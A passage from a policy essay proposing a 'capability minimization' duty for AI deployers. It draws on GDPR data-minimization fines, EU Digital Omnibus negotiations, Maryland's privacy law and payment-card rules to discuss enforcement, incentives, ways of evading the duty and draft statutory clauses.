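From at least 2014, managers at the clothing retailer H&M's customer service center in Nuremberg recorded details of employees' private lives. After even a short absence, team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with the employee. Notes on private matters stayed permanently on a network drive, according to the EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020). Paul, in *H&M Fined for GDPR Breaches After Surveillance Claims by Watchdog*, mentions records of illnesses and information about family members.

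The practice came to light in October 2019, when a security failure opened the files to the entire company for several hours, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* (2020). The Hamburg authority fined H&M €35.3 million a year later. H&M admitted shortcomings, apologized, and promised compensation to everyone who had worked at the center for at least a month since May 2018. No court appears to have reviewed the fine.

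H&M's notes were clearly excessive, even without comparing them with a smaller set that would have served as well. A manager who plans shifts needs to know that an employee is back, but hardly ever needs a permanent file on the employee's family.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. After press reports, the French data protection authority (CNIL) inspected two warehouses and an office in November 2019. It fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes two main objections.

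One concerned three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans. The first flagged an item if the worker had scanned it less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The second recorded periods of at least ten minutes without a scan, and the third, interruptions of one to ten minutes. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to control its stock closely, but considered these indicators excessive because supervisors already had plenty of other real-time information.

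The CNIL's other objection was that Amazon kept every detail about every worker for 31 days. It thought real-time data and weekly summaries would be enough to help a struggling worker, plan shifts and assess performance.

The Conseil d'État agreed with only the second objection. On December 23, 2025, it held that the three indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required. It upheld the finding that Amazon had breached data minimization and reduced the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, summarizes the ruling.

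PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning on each indicator. The 1.25-second alert applied to one of four main tasks and was used to find storage errors, not to set the worker's pace. The ten-minute indicator did not count shorter pauses, and the third covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The court held that Amazon had to show why it needed to store each indicator for 31 days and had failed to do so. The €15 million fine also covers breaches that Amazon did not contest, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for its video surveillance.

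### Obvious excess and close judgments

| | Original fine | Fine after court review | Excess that the authority established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Wohnen | €14.5 million | €900,000, open to appeal | An archive without a delete function |
| H&M | €35.3 million | No known ruling | Permanent notes on private lives |
| Amazon France Logistique | €32 million | €15 million | All indicators on all workers for 31 days |

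The findings in the last column involve data that an organization kept wholesale, without a reason for each item. An authority can show that this is excessive without working out the exact minimum. Amazon couldn't justify keeping its data for 31 days, so the CNIL did not have to prove that seven days was the right period.

The finding that failed required a closer judgment, because the CNIL and the court disagreed about whether Amazon needed the ten-minute indicator. In the Deutsche Wohnen case, the court accepted the breach but reduced the fine because it thought the breach less serious. These three well-known cases are not a representative sample of the 2,685 fines, and companies are more likely to contest a large fine than a small one. Still, the pattern fits the ruling in *Mousse*, where the railway did not need the customer's title to sell a ticket.

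If courts treated AI cases as they have treated data cases, an authority would win against a city office that gave a frontier agent access to every file without testing any other system. It would have much more trouble if the office had tested a mid-sized model and rejected it for falling two points short of the adequacy threshold. This inference suggests that a duty of capability minimization would mostly catch careless deployers.

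### Staff, money and delay

For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed officials from data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many said they had too few staff and too little money, and that the volume of complaints left them little time for investigations of their own.

This matters for minimization because people rarely know enough about an organization's files to complain that it keeps too much. An employee at H&M could not easily see what was on the managers' drive. A resident who gets a good reply from the city office would have even less reason to ask which model wrote it. An authority that waited for complaints would therefore rarely hear of a breach.

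According to the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures*, every fine it imposes goes to the French state budget, so fines don't solve the regulator's funding problem. The CNIL still has to pay for its investigations with the money the government gives it, while a company like Amazon can afford to contest each point.

Enforcement has often been slow. Amazon's case took four years from inspection to fine and another two to the court's ruling. Deutsche Wohnen received its reduced fine almost nine years after the authority's first objection, and the *Schrems* case took even longer. H&M, by contrast, was fined within a year of the security failure that exposed the evidence. Old tenant files change little in nine years, so even a late ruling can lead to their deletion.

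### What changed after 2018

Even a slow authority could have a large effect if the threat of a fine leads thousands of companies to delete data. Economists have looked for this effect by comparing European organizations with others before and after the GDPR began to apply on May 25, 2018.

Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider, which rents storage and computing power to other companies. They compared European firms with similar American ones. The basic calculation is

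effect = (change in the EU) − (change in the US)

The comparison uses the American firms to estimate what European firms would have done without the law. If cloud storage became cheaper everywhere, for example, both groups would store more, and the subtraction would remove that shared increase.

The study found that European firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms. "Relative" is important here. Suppose European storage grew from 100 to 148 units while American storage grew from 100 to 200. European firms would then have 26% less than if they had kept pace, because

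148 / 200 = 0.74

but they would still store almost half as much again as before.

The gap is large, and it is the best evidence that the GDPR as a whole made firms hold less data than they otherwise would have. But a count of gigabytes doesn't show whether the missing data were personal or surplus. A firm that dropped a useful analysis because of legal costs would reduce its storage, just as a firm that deleted old bank statements would. Demirer and colleagues treat the GDPR as an increase in the price of data, and estimate that firms reacted as if data had become about 20% more expensive on average. That increase could come from lawyers' fees, security, record-keeping or the fear of fines as easily as from the duty to minimize.

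In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after the GDPR took effect. Many of these vendors receive data about the sites' visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU.

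By the end of 2018 the overall decline had disappeared, although some of it persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Websites had been more likely to drop small vendors, which temporarily increased the share of the largest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Caution about the first fines may explain this pattern better than a lasting judgment that the dropped vendors were unnecessary, since websites brought so many back.

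Counting vendors is also an indirect way to measure how much data is collected. A website that replaces three small vendors with one large one lowers its count, but the large vendor may learn more about each visitor than the three did together.

A different part of the GDPR, the right to refuse tracking, can produce a similar reduction. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used data from a company that tracked visitors across travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. The number probably fell because some visitors refused tracking, not because the websites decided they needed less data.

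None of the three designs can isolate the effect of Article 5(1)(c), because the GDPR's rules on minimization, consent, security, records and fines all applied to the same organizations from the same day. Subtracting the American trend removes influences that both continents share, but the result still reflects the whole GDPR. American firms also had to follow the law for their European customers, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

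To measure the effect of the minimization rule alone, researchers would need some organizations that had to minimize and others that did not, with every other duty the same. A legislature could make this comparison possible for AI by introducing capability minimization in one sector or region a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare which models deployers used, what they paid and how many incidents they reported. Incidents would matter most, because a move to smaller models would not by itself show that the duty had made anyone safer.

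### An audit file for AI

An auditor of capability minimization would need equivalents of the documents that data protection authorities already examine. No authority has audited this duty, so the equivalents in the right-hand column below are proposals based on the privacy record.

| What the auditor wants to know | File on personal data | File on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Record of processing | List of tasks, with an adequacy threshold for each |
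| Why would less not do? | Impact assessment | Test results for every system the deployer rejected |
| What does the organization actually use? | Database contents and access logs | Log of the model, version and tools behind each request |
| When does it have to stop or reconsider? | Retention schedule | Expiry dates for permissions and a date for the next comparison |

The results for rejected systems matter most, because Amazon lacked the equivalent. If the city office uses a frontier agent but has no results for the mid-sized model, it cannot show that it needed the agent. The file should record every test attempt in full and show that the office set its threshold before it saw the scores.

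A version history would record each change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, with its date, reason and test results at the time. Without it, an auditor who found a problem in October could not tell whether the system answering residents was still the one that passed its test in March.

Some of this is easier than auditing data. An organization can copy a customer list to a laptop without leaving any record, but every request to a rented model passes through the provider, which usually counts it and charges for it. The invoice is therefore evidence that the deployer did not write. Suppose the office's rules allow the frontier agent to handle 2,000 difficult emails a year, and each takes about 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words by which providers charge). If the invoice shows 40 million tokens for the frontier model, the agent handled about

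40,000,000 / 2,000 = 20,000 emails

or ten times as many as the rules allow. The auditor could discover this without reading any of them.

The check fails when a model comes as part of an office software package at a fixed price, or when a product switches between models automatically and doesn't report which one it used. It also fails when a model runs on the office's own computers, because there is no invoice. A statute could require deployers to buy only products that identify which model produced each answer.

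An auditor also has to read some emails to find out whether the office labeled them honestly. Suppose the auditor picks 20 at random from those that the agent handled as "difficult". If a fifth of all such emails were in fact routine, the chance that the sample would contain none of the routine ones is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

If only 1% were routine, the chance would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

A short inspection would almost certainly expose widespread misuse of the agent and would probably miss occasional misuse.

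The logs could themselves breach data minimization if the office stored every message to prove its choice of model, because residents' emails contain addresses and details of debts and illnesses. Deutsche Wohnen faced a similar conflict between keeping documents for the tax authorities and deleting them for its tenants. The office could avoid most of this problem by logging only the time, task, model, version and tools for each request. It could keep the full text of a few hundred test emails under strict access rules and delete them on a fixed date.

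Time is a harder problem because providers replace their models within months and eventually switch the old ones off. If the city office changed models every six months, it would go through about 12 in the six years between the inspection of Amazon's warehouses and the court's ruling. An authority can still search an old database, but it can't test a hosted model after the provider withdraws it. It would have to rely on the outputs and scores the office saved. That makes the office's own record more important and gives the office more reason to present it favorably. For open-weight models, the office could keep a copy of the exact version it tested.

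A deployer also can't produce the whole file alone. The ICO's guidance on AI and security says that very few organizations build their AI systems entirely in-house, and advises buyers and suppliers to share enough information for each to assess the risks. For capability minimization, that information would include notice of every change to a model, since a provider may update a model without renaming it.

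### The auditors that six AI companies will hire

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

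These commitments concern the safety of what the six companies build, not the choice of model for a task. An auditor could therefore approve a provider's controls while its customers used the most capable model for simple tasks such as sorting mail. The commitments are also voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors could still help deployers if the companies published the auditors' findings. The city office cannot test how well a frontier model resists hidden instructions across thousands of attacks, or tell whether a provider changed the model in June. An auditor with access to the provider's records could check both, and the office could add the findings to its own file, though it would still have to test the models on its own mail.

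## Incentives and ways around the rule

The more organizations gain by ignoring the rule, the more violations auditors have to catch. Companies have strong reasons to keep surplus personal data, and they have found several ways to do so that look lawful from outside. Deployers choosing an AI system, by contrast, have a reason to avoid surplus capability, because it usually costs money with every use.

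### Why companies keep data they don't need

Storing data costs very little. If a cloud provider charges two cents per gigabyte per month, a shop that keeps 10 kilobytes on each of a million customers pays 20 cents a month. Paying a lawyer for an hour to decide which fields to delete would cost more than ten years of storage.

Data may also become valuable later, as *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (CIPL, 2025) argues. Its examples include traffic records that help planners decide where to build roads, and old patient records that reveal early signs of a disease. A company can't go back and collect such data years afterward, so companies have a reason to collect everything in case they need it later. The paper comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton. More than 85 member companies help to fund the centre.

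Most of the harm from a leak falls on other people. Let v be the expected value of keeping a customer's record for a year, c the cost of storing it, p the chance of a leak, f what a leak would cost the company, and h what it would cost the customer. The company gains by keeping the record if

v > c + p × f

but company and customer together are better off without it if

v < c + p × (f + h)

With invented figures of v = €0.10, c = €0.001, p = 1%, f = €1 and h = €50, keeping the record costs the company about one cent and earns it ten cents. The total expected cost is 51 cents, so keeping it does more harm than good, but the company has no financial reason to delete it.

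Fines are supposed to raise f. In the *Digi* case, the Hungarian authority's fine came to about 77 cents for each person whose data the hacker could reach. CIPL also lists savings from holding less data, such as lower operating costs, fewer requests from people to see their files, and less for an attacker to steal. These savings are real, but a company must weigh them against future uses whose value nobody can yet estimate, and an optimistic manager can always assume the value is high.

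### Consent, legal bases and "anonymous" data

Besides describing their purposes broadly, companies have designed their websites to make agreeing to tracking easier than refusing it. They gain from this because a visitor's agreement gives them a legal basis for data they might otherwise have to do without. In December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 participants in which removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

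Consent doesn't release a company from data minimization, as the CJEU's *Schrems* ruling on advertising confirmed. But an authority that receives a complaint about tracking often looks first at whether the person agreed to it.

A company can also change its legal basis when it loses the old one. Meta relied on users' consent for personalized advertising until the GDPR took effect in May 2018, then on its contract with them. After the Irish authority rejected the contract as a basis in January 2023 and fined it €390 million, Meta moved to legitimate interests in April. The CJEU ruled against that basis in July, and in November Meta returned to consent, with a paid subscription as the alternative. The advertising continued throughout the more than five years between the first switch and the last, and each change gave the authorities a new legal question to answer.

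Data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so a company can avoid minimization altogether by calling its data anonymous. Avast, a Czech maker of antivirus software, passed the browsing histories of around 100 million users to a subsidiary that sold insights about consumers' behavior. Avast said it had anonymized the histories, but the Czech data protection authority found that at least some of the users could be identified again, and fined the company about €13.9 million in 2024. Even without names, a list of visited web pages can identify someone, for example if it includes the person's own profile page.

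The last method is to keep data to improve the service. Amazon kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, partly, it said, to improve speech recognition. American law lets companies keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, rejected Amazon's reason, and Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million. A speech recognizer can always make fewer mistakes, so a company that accepts improvement as a purpose for keeping data will never have to delete it.

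### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Companies can also ask lawmakers to change the law. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital legislation. Its proposed Article 88c would let a company rely on legitimate interests when it needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system. The company would not need people's consent unless another law required it, but it could not rely on legitimate interests if those people's interests outweighed its own.

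The Commission presented this as a clarification. Commissioner Michael McGrath pointed out that the European Data Protection Board had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI, subject to conditions, RTÉ reported. In their February 2026 opinion, the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor saw no need for the new article, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the negotiations. The two bodies wanted more transparency and clarity about the right to object if lawmakers kept the article.

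Article 88c would require a company to take measures to respect data minimization when choosing its sources and when training and testing the model. That list omits operating the finished system, although the article's first paragraph covers operation. The omission probably matters little, because the proposal's explanatory text keeps all the GDPR's other principles in force, including data minimization under Article 5(1)(c).

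A less noticed part of the proposal, on decisions that software makes alone, comes closer to capability minimization. The GDPR permits such decisions, for example on whether to offer someone a loan, if they are necessary for a contract. The Commission would let a company treat a decision as necessary even if an employee could have made it. Under the explanatory text, a company with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. This is a rule about choosing between systems, but the company would not have to consider using an employee instead, and it could keep whichever system performs best because the rule covers only equally effective alternatives.

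The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position on Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments explicitly opposed the article in a compromise text of April 15, 2026. A further compromise in May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

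In September, companies objected in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the latest compromise did not "correct course" on the issues that matter most for AI development in Europe. On October 21 the governments' ambassadors agreed on a position that restores the clause, now as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. Germany's main criticism concerned trade secrets rather than this clause.

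Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's text keeps the balancing test because the test is part of the legal basis itself. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data, such as health records, is allowed in a training set only if it ends up there incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, prevent the model from revealing it.

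The Council may have dropped the Commission's explicit mention of data minimization. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, describes the article's safeguards as references to the existing right to object and to the general duty to take measures to comply with the GDPR. If there are no other safeguards, the mention is gone, but Article 5(1)(c) would still apply, as it does to any other use of personal data, so only the emphasis would be lost.

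The Council also rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have exempted companies from the GDPR for information about people they couldn't identify. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes this as keeping the existing definition. But a new article keeps part of the Commission's idea for pseudonymized data, where a code replaces the person's name. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for an outside recipient who can't identify anyone, so that recipient would have no duty to minimize them. The GDPR would apply again if the recipient passed the data to someone who could identify the people.

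Other parts of the Council's text would restrict design tricks. Sites would have to let visitors refuse cookies with one click and, after a refusal, wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months.

None of this is law, and negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the center-right EPP group as weakening privacy.

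### Industry's case and noyb's objection

CIPL argues that data minimization has never prohibited large datasets and should not do so for AI. A company may need to know applicants' race or gender to check whether its recruitment software discriminates on those grounds. The German data protection authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have also accepted that developers may process large datasets to prevent harmful bias. CIPL adds that developers often learn which data matter only after testing a model, and that deleting old training data may prevent them from correcting the model's mistakes.

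The argument about bias is sound, since "adequate" has always set a minimum as well as a maximum. The argument about future relevance is weaker, because it would justify keeping almost anything. CIPL's own overview of official guidance includes the British regulator's position that an organization should not process more data merely because it might be useful later. It also includes the EU data protection supervisor's reminder that more data do not automatically improve a model.

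CIPL recommends a stricter test than its general argument suggests. A company would define its purpose and how it will measure success, consider less intrusive methods, explain why they were not enough, and show how a smaller dataset would change the results. It would also ask whether the benefit of more data levels off. If an authority could demand the test's results, many companies would struggle to produce them. The same steps would suit a capability duty, with a smaller model in place of a smaller dataset.

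noyb sees the Council's text as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its reading, companies could use almost any personal data for AI, including old chats and posts, because the law would presume that their interests prevail. It also argues that the biggest beneficiaries would be large American companies, which hold far more data than their European competitors.

Cornelißen and Rudl both report that the balancing test remains. If so, the claim that such processing would become automatically lawful goes too far. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues more cautiously in *The Digital Omnibus* that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption in favor of large-scale reuse. That seems plausible, because a judge balancing the interests may give more weight to one that the legislature has singled out. The right to object may not correct this, because there is no obvious way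 to remove one person's contribution from a trained model, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out.

The minimization rule would remain in the GDPR, but the amount of data it allows depends on the purpose, and almost any text can be useful for developing a general-purpose model. The Cologne court had already accepted, at least provisionally, that Meta had no less intrusive way to train its models equally well. A legislature can therefore weaken minimization without changing the rule's wording, by approving a purpose that requires nearly all available data.

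### Do AI deployers have the same motives?

The motive to keep options open is much weaker for AI. Data that a company doesn't collect now may be unavailable later, but the city office can use a small model this year and rent a larger one next year if its mail becomes more difficult. It loses little by waiting except the work of switching.

Providers usually charge more for stronger models, and customers who rent models over the internet often pay for each request.

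A router is software that sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) reported that their open-source router, RouteLLM, kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by about 85% on a test of conversation and 45% on a test of general knowledge. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that the savings depend on how many requests are easy. OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

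For the city office, suppose that the mid-sized model costs one cent per email and the frontier agent 50 cents. Both prices are invented. Using the agent for all 100,000 emails would cost €50,000 a year. If a router sent only the 2,000 difficult ones to the agent, the office would pay

98,000 × €0.01 + 2,000 × €0.50 = €1,980

An office that watches its budget would do most of what capability minimization requires without any law, simply to save money. Data protection has never had a comparable financial incentive, because deleting a data field saves almost nothing.

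However, the incentive is to save money, and the cheapest adequate system is not always the least capable one. A provider may sell a strong model below cost to attract customers. Many offices also pay a fixed monthly price per employee, so hard requests cost them no more than easy ones. These offices have little financial reason to avoid surplus capability, just as a shop has little financial reason to delete surplus data when storage is cheap.

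### What pushes deployers toward stronger models

Falling prices could reverse the incentive even for an office that pays per email. The mid-sized model produces 15,000 unusable drafts a year, and the agent produces 6,000. Suppose rewriting each one costs €3 in clerk time.

| Yearly cost | Mid-sized model | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | €1,000 | €50,000 |
| Rewriting unusable drafts | €45,000 | €18,000 |
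| **Total** | **€46,000** | **€68,000** |
| **Total if both models' fees fall by 90%** | **€45,100** | **€23,000** |

At first the office saves €22,000 a year with the mid-sized model. After the price cut, the agent is cheaper by about the same amount. A cut of only 45% would make the two cost roughly the same. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Clerks' wages do not fall like this, so a duty that requires the cheaper choice today could cost the office a lot of money in two years.

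The convenience of having one model for everything also encourages companies to use a more capable model than a task needs. They may worry that customers will notice if a competitor's assistant is cleverer, and so want the strongest model even for questions about opening hours.

Managers probably also want to avoid blame. If a cheap model misdirects a report of a gas leak, people will first ask why the office didn't pay for a better one, but if the frontier agent makes the same mistake, the manager can answer that the office bought the best system available. The manager therefore has a personal reason to exceed the minimum, even if the agent's extra abilities make a rare hijacking much worse. This is an inference from how organizations tend to assign responsibility. A statute could weaken the motive by protecting deployers who chose an adequate system and documented their tests.

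As with data, part of the harm would fall on others, and the price of the model does not include that risk. If an attacker used the office's agent to break into another organization's network, the office might pay some compensation but would hardly bear the whole loss.

### Likely ways around a capability duty

No deployer has yet had reason to evade capability minimization, so the methods below are predictions based on the record of data minimization and on how the duty would work.

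The simplest way around the rule would be to inflate the adequacy threshold. An office that wants the frontier agent could require 93% of drafts to be usable, knowing that only that agent, at 94%, meets the threshold. An authority could compare the threshold with the standard the office accepted before. If 83% of clerks' own first drafts needed no major correction, and nobody complained, the office would have to explain why software must do so much better. It can have a good reason, such as that clerks ask a colleague when they are unsure and a model may not.

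A deployer could also test the smaller model badly, for example by giving it poor instructions, old software or unusually difficult emails. This would be harder to detect than a missing test because the result would look like evidence. An authority could repeat the test itself on a sample of the office's emails, or let the smaller model's provider propose the setup. The provider wants a good result, so its setup would show what the model can do at its best.

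Several modest systems can add up to a strong one. Suppose that a small model solves a difficult problem 40% of the time, that its attempts are independent, and that a second program can recognize a correct answer. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. But at the invented prices above, the city office could run the mid-sized model 50 times for the price of one frontier agent run. If the duty applied to each model separately, every part of such a system could pass even if the whole could do things that none of them could do alone. The authority would need to assess the combination, including its tools. It should not prohibit all combinations, because routers are combinations too, and they help deployers use less capability.

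Finally, a statute would probably exempt pilot projects, since an office can't learn what a frontier agent adds without trying it. But a pilot might never end. Digi's test database was meant for a repair and stayed in place for nearly 18 months. If a provider released a new model every six months, an office could extend a six-month exemption indefinitely by restarting its pilot with each release. To prevent this, the statute could limit the number of emails as well as the time, and apply the same limit to all versions of the system combined. A limit of 5,000 emails, for example, would give the office enough results to compare the two systems but would not let it run its whole mail service on the exemption.

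## Standard, fixed list or internal policy

The form of a capability duty partly determines how easily a deployer could get around it. A legislature could set a standard, such as "no more capability than necessary", and leave regulators and courts to apply it case by case. It could instead set a bright-line rule by publishing a list of the systems that deployers may use for each task. A company could also write its own internal policy.

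### Who works out the answer, and when

Rules and standards differ mainly in timing, according to Kaplow (1992) in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because people subject to it must predict what a court will decide, and the court must then examine each case.

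A rule is more likely to be worth its cost if many people face the same question. Suppose that a regulator would spend €2 million on testing AI systems and writing a table of permitted ones. Looking up the answer would cost a deployer €200, whereas testing products and taking legal advice under a standard would cost €4,000. For n deployers, the table is cheaper overall if

2,000,000 + 200n < 4,000n

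which is true once n exceeds about 526. Thousands of offices sort mail, so a table could pay for itself there, but not for a task that only ten deployers have. The figures are invented. If the regulator had to repeat its tests every six months, more than 526 deployers would have to use the table in each half-year.

Kaplow also expects people to follow the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. The French railway in *Mousse* waited more than four years to learn that it could not require customers to give a title. If a rule had specifically banned that requirement, the railway's lawyers could have found this out in an afternoon.

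A table with three rows will prohibit some harmless uses and permit some dangerous ones. Expanding it to 500 rows would reduce these errors, but somebody would have to write and update the rows, and every deployer would have to find the right one.

### Maryland's standard and its ban

The AI Now Institute, an American organization that researches the social effects of AI, argues that general data minimization duties are under-enforced and that specific bans work better. The European record supports the first claim, since authorities have few staff and their cases take years. The second claim has less support, because a ban also needs someone to enforce it. The best comparison would come from a law that contains both a general duty and specific bans and has one enforcer, and Maryland now has such a law.

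The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act took effect on October 1, 2025. It lets a business collect ordinary personal data only if doing so is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. *Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, explains that sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" for the same purpose, even if the consumer consents to its collection. Other states let businesses collect sensitive data with consent.

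The wording deals with one weakness of the GDPR, which lets a company choose its own purpose. In Maryland, the customer's request determines what is necessary. A running app may record a user's heart rate if the user asked for a heart-rate display, but it can't justify collecting it by adding "improving our advertising" to its terms. "Strictly necessary" is still a standard, though, and Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* predicts that enforcement by the state's attorney general will settle how far it reaches.

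The act also has a bright-line rule that no business may sell sensitive data, even with consent. An investigator who finds a contract and a payment for such data has most of the evidence needed to prove a violation, whereas showing that data were not strictly necessary would require understanding the product and how it might work without them.

Maryland has few people to do this. In its *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), the Maryland Office of the Attorney General told legislators that it had no technologists and only one attorney qualified to investigate privacy cases, who could work on them only part of the time. Connecticut, a smaller state, had six attorneys and a technical expert. The Maryland office had asked for four more staff and received none, so it planned "limited to no proactive sweeps". It considers such sweeps a typical part of enforcing a law like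 this, since consumers seldom notice privacy violations.

Fines can reach $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeated violations, but consumers cannot sue under the act. Burstein and Del Priore (2025), in *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law MODPA*, note that the act does not cover processing before April 1, 2026, and that until April 2027 the attorney general must consider giving a business 60 days to correct an alleged violation. No enforcement decision appears to have been published yet, so nobody can say whether businesses obey the ban on sales better than the necessity standard.

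Even the fixed part soon needed an update. *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act (MODPA)*, a guide from Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, reports that a 2026 amendment extended "sensitive data" to data that a business infers. A shop that infers from someone's purchases that they have diabetes learns much the same thing as a shop that asks them.

The act exempts federal, state and local government, according to *Data Privacy in Maryland*, the attorney general's guide, so it would not cover the city office. A legislature that added capability minimization to a consumer law of this type would need to include public bodies explicitly.

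### The security code on a payment card

The payment card industry has a much simpler rule. After a bank authorizes a payment, the merchant may not keep the card's three- or four-digit security code, even encrypted. The rule is part of PCI DSS, a security standard from a council that the major card companies founded. Card companies and banks impose it on merchants by contract. Outside assessors check large merchants every year, while many small ones assess themselves.

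An assessor can search a shop's databases and logs for stored codes without asking what the shop wanted them for. The rule can be this strict because the code is used to check that a buyer has the card at the time of the purchase, and the shop no longer needs it once the bank has approved the payment.

Compliance is hard to measure. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, reported that 55.4% of the organizations it studied fully complied in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. But full compliance means meeting hundreds of requirements, so an organization that stores no card verification codes can still fail because of an outdated firewall. The figures show only that clear, checkable rules do not guarantee compliance.

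Shops can also break the rule by accident. After attackers stole data from British Airways in 2018, Britain's privacy regulator found that the airline had been storing card details in plain text since December 2015, usually with the security code. Staff had left a testing feature switched on by mistake. The airline had no business reason to keep the codes, so the regulator did not have to weigh one.

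AI permissions offer close parallels. A system that only drafts replies never needs to delete a resident's file, and an inspector can check whether it is able to. A model's general ability has no such clear boundary, because the skill that helps it understand a complicated complaint may also help it write a convincing fraudulent letter.

### How fixed rules age

The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A fixed threshold like this can become outdated, and the bill would require a Commerce Department official to review it at least every two years, taking into account how much more efficient training has become.

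Suppose that developers need a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. After two years, a model that now requires 10²⁶ calculations would need

10²⁶ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

and would fall well below the threshold. But the bill only lets the official raise the threshold, so the review could exempt more models and never bring this one back under the law. The restriction protects small developers from new duties, at the price of a rule that may lose track of the danger.

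The same bill uses a fixed number to determine which models it covers and a standard to determine how safe they must be. Under the standard, the most heavily regulated developers would need to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This wording won't go out of date, but a developer can't know in advance exactly how a regulator will weigh a medical discovery against a small chance of a disaster.

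### Five draft clauses

A capability duty could combine the two forms similarly. The five clauses below are illustrative drafts, applied to the city office and its three systems. The office's thresholds are again 95% for sorting and 80% for usable drafts, so the classifier is adequate for sorting and the mid-sized model for both tasks.

(a) A general duty:

> A deployer shall use the least capable available AI system that performs the task adequately.

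The office can be confident that a frontier agent is more capable than it needs for reading postcodes, but it can't know whether an authority will accept 80% as the threshold for drafts, or whether it should have tested ten products instead of three. By the time a court decides these questions, the provider may have withdrawn the model. The clause would not need rewriting, but each new small model could change what the clause requires.

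This clause could also require the less safe model. In the earlier comparison of two models that could only send replies, the weaker one did more harm, but the clause would require it unless "adequately" also meant safely.

(b) A table of tasks:

> For each task in the table, a deployer shall not use an AI system above the tier shown.

| Task | Highest permitted tier |
|---|---|
| Sorting incoming mail | Tier 1: programs built for a single task |
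| Drafting replies for staff to check | Tier 2: language models on the regulator's list |
| Analyzing planning appeals | Tier 3: any model |

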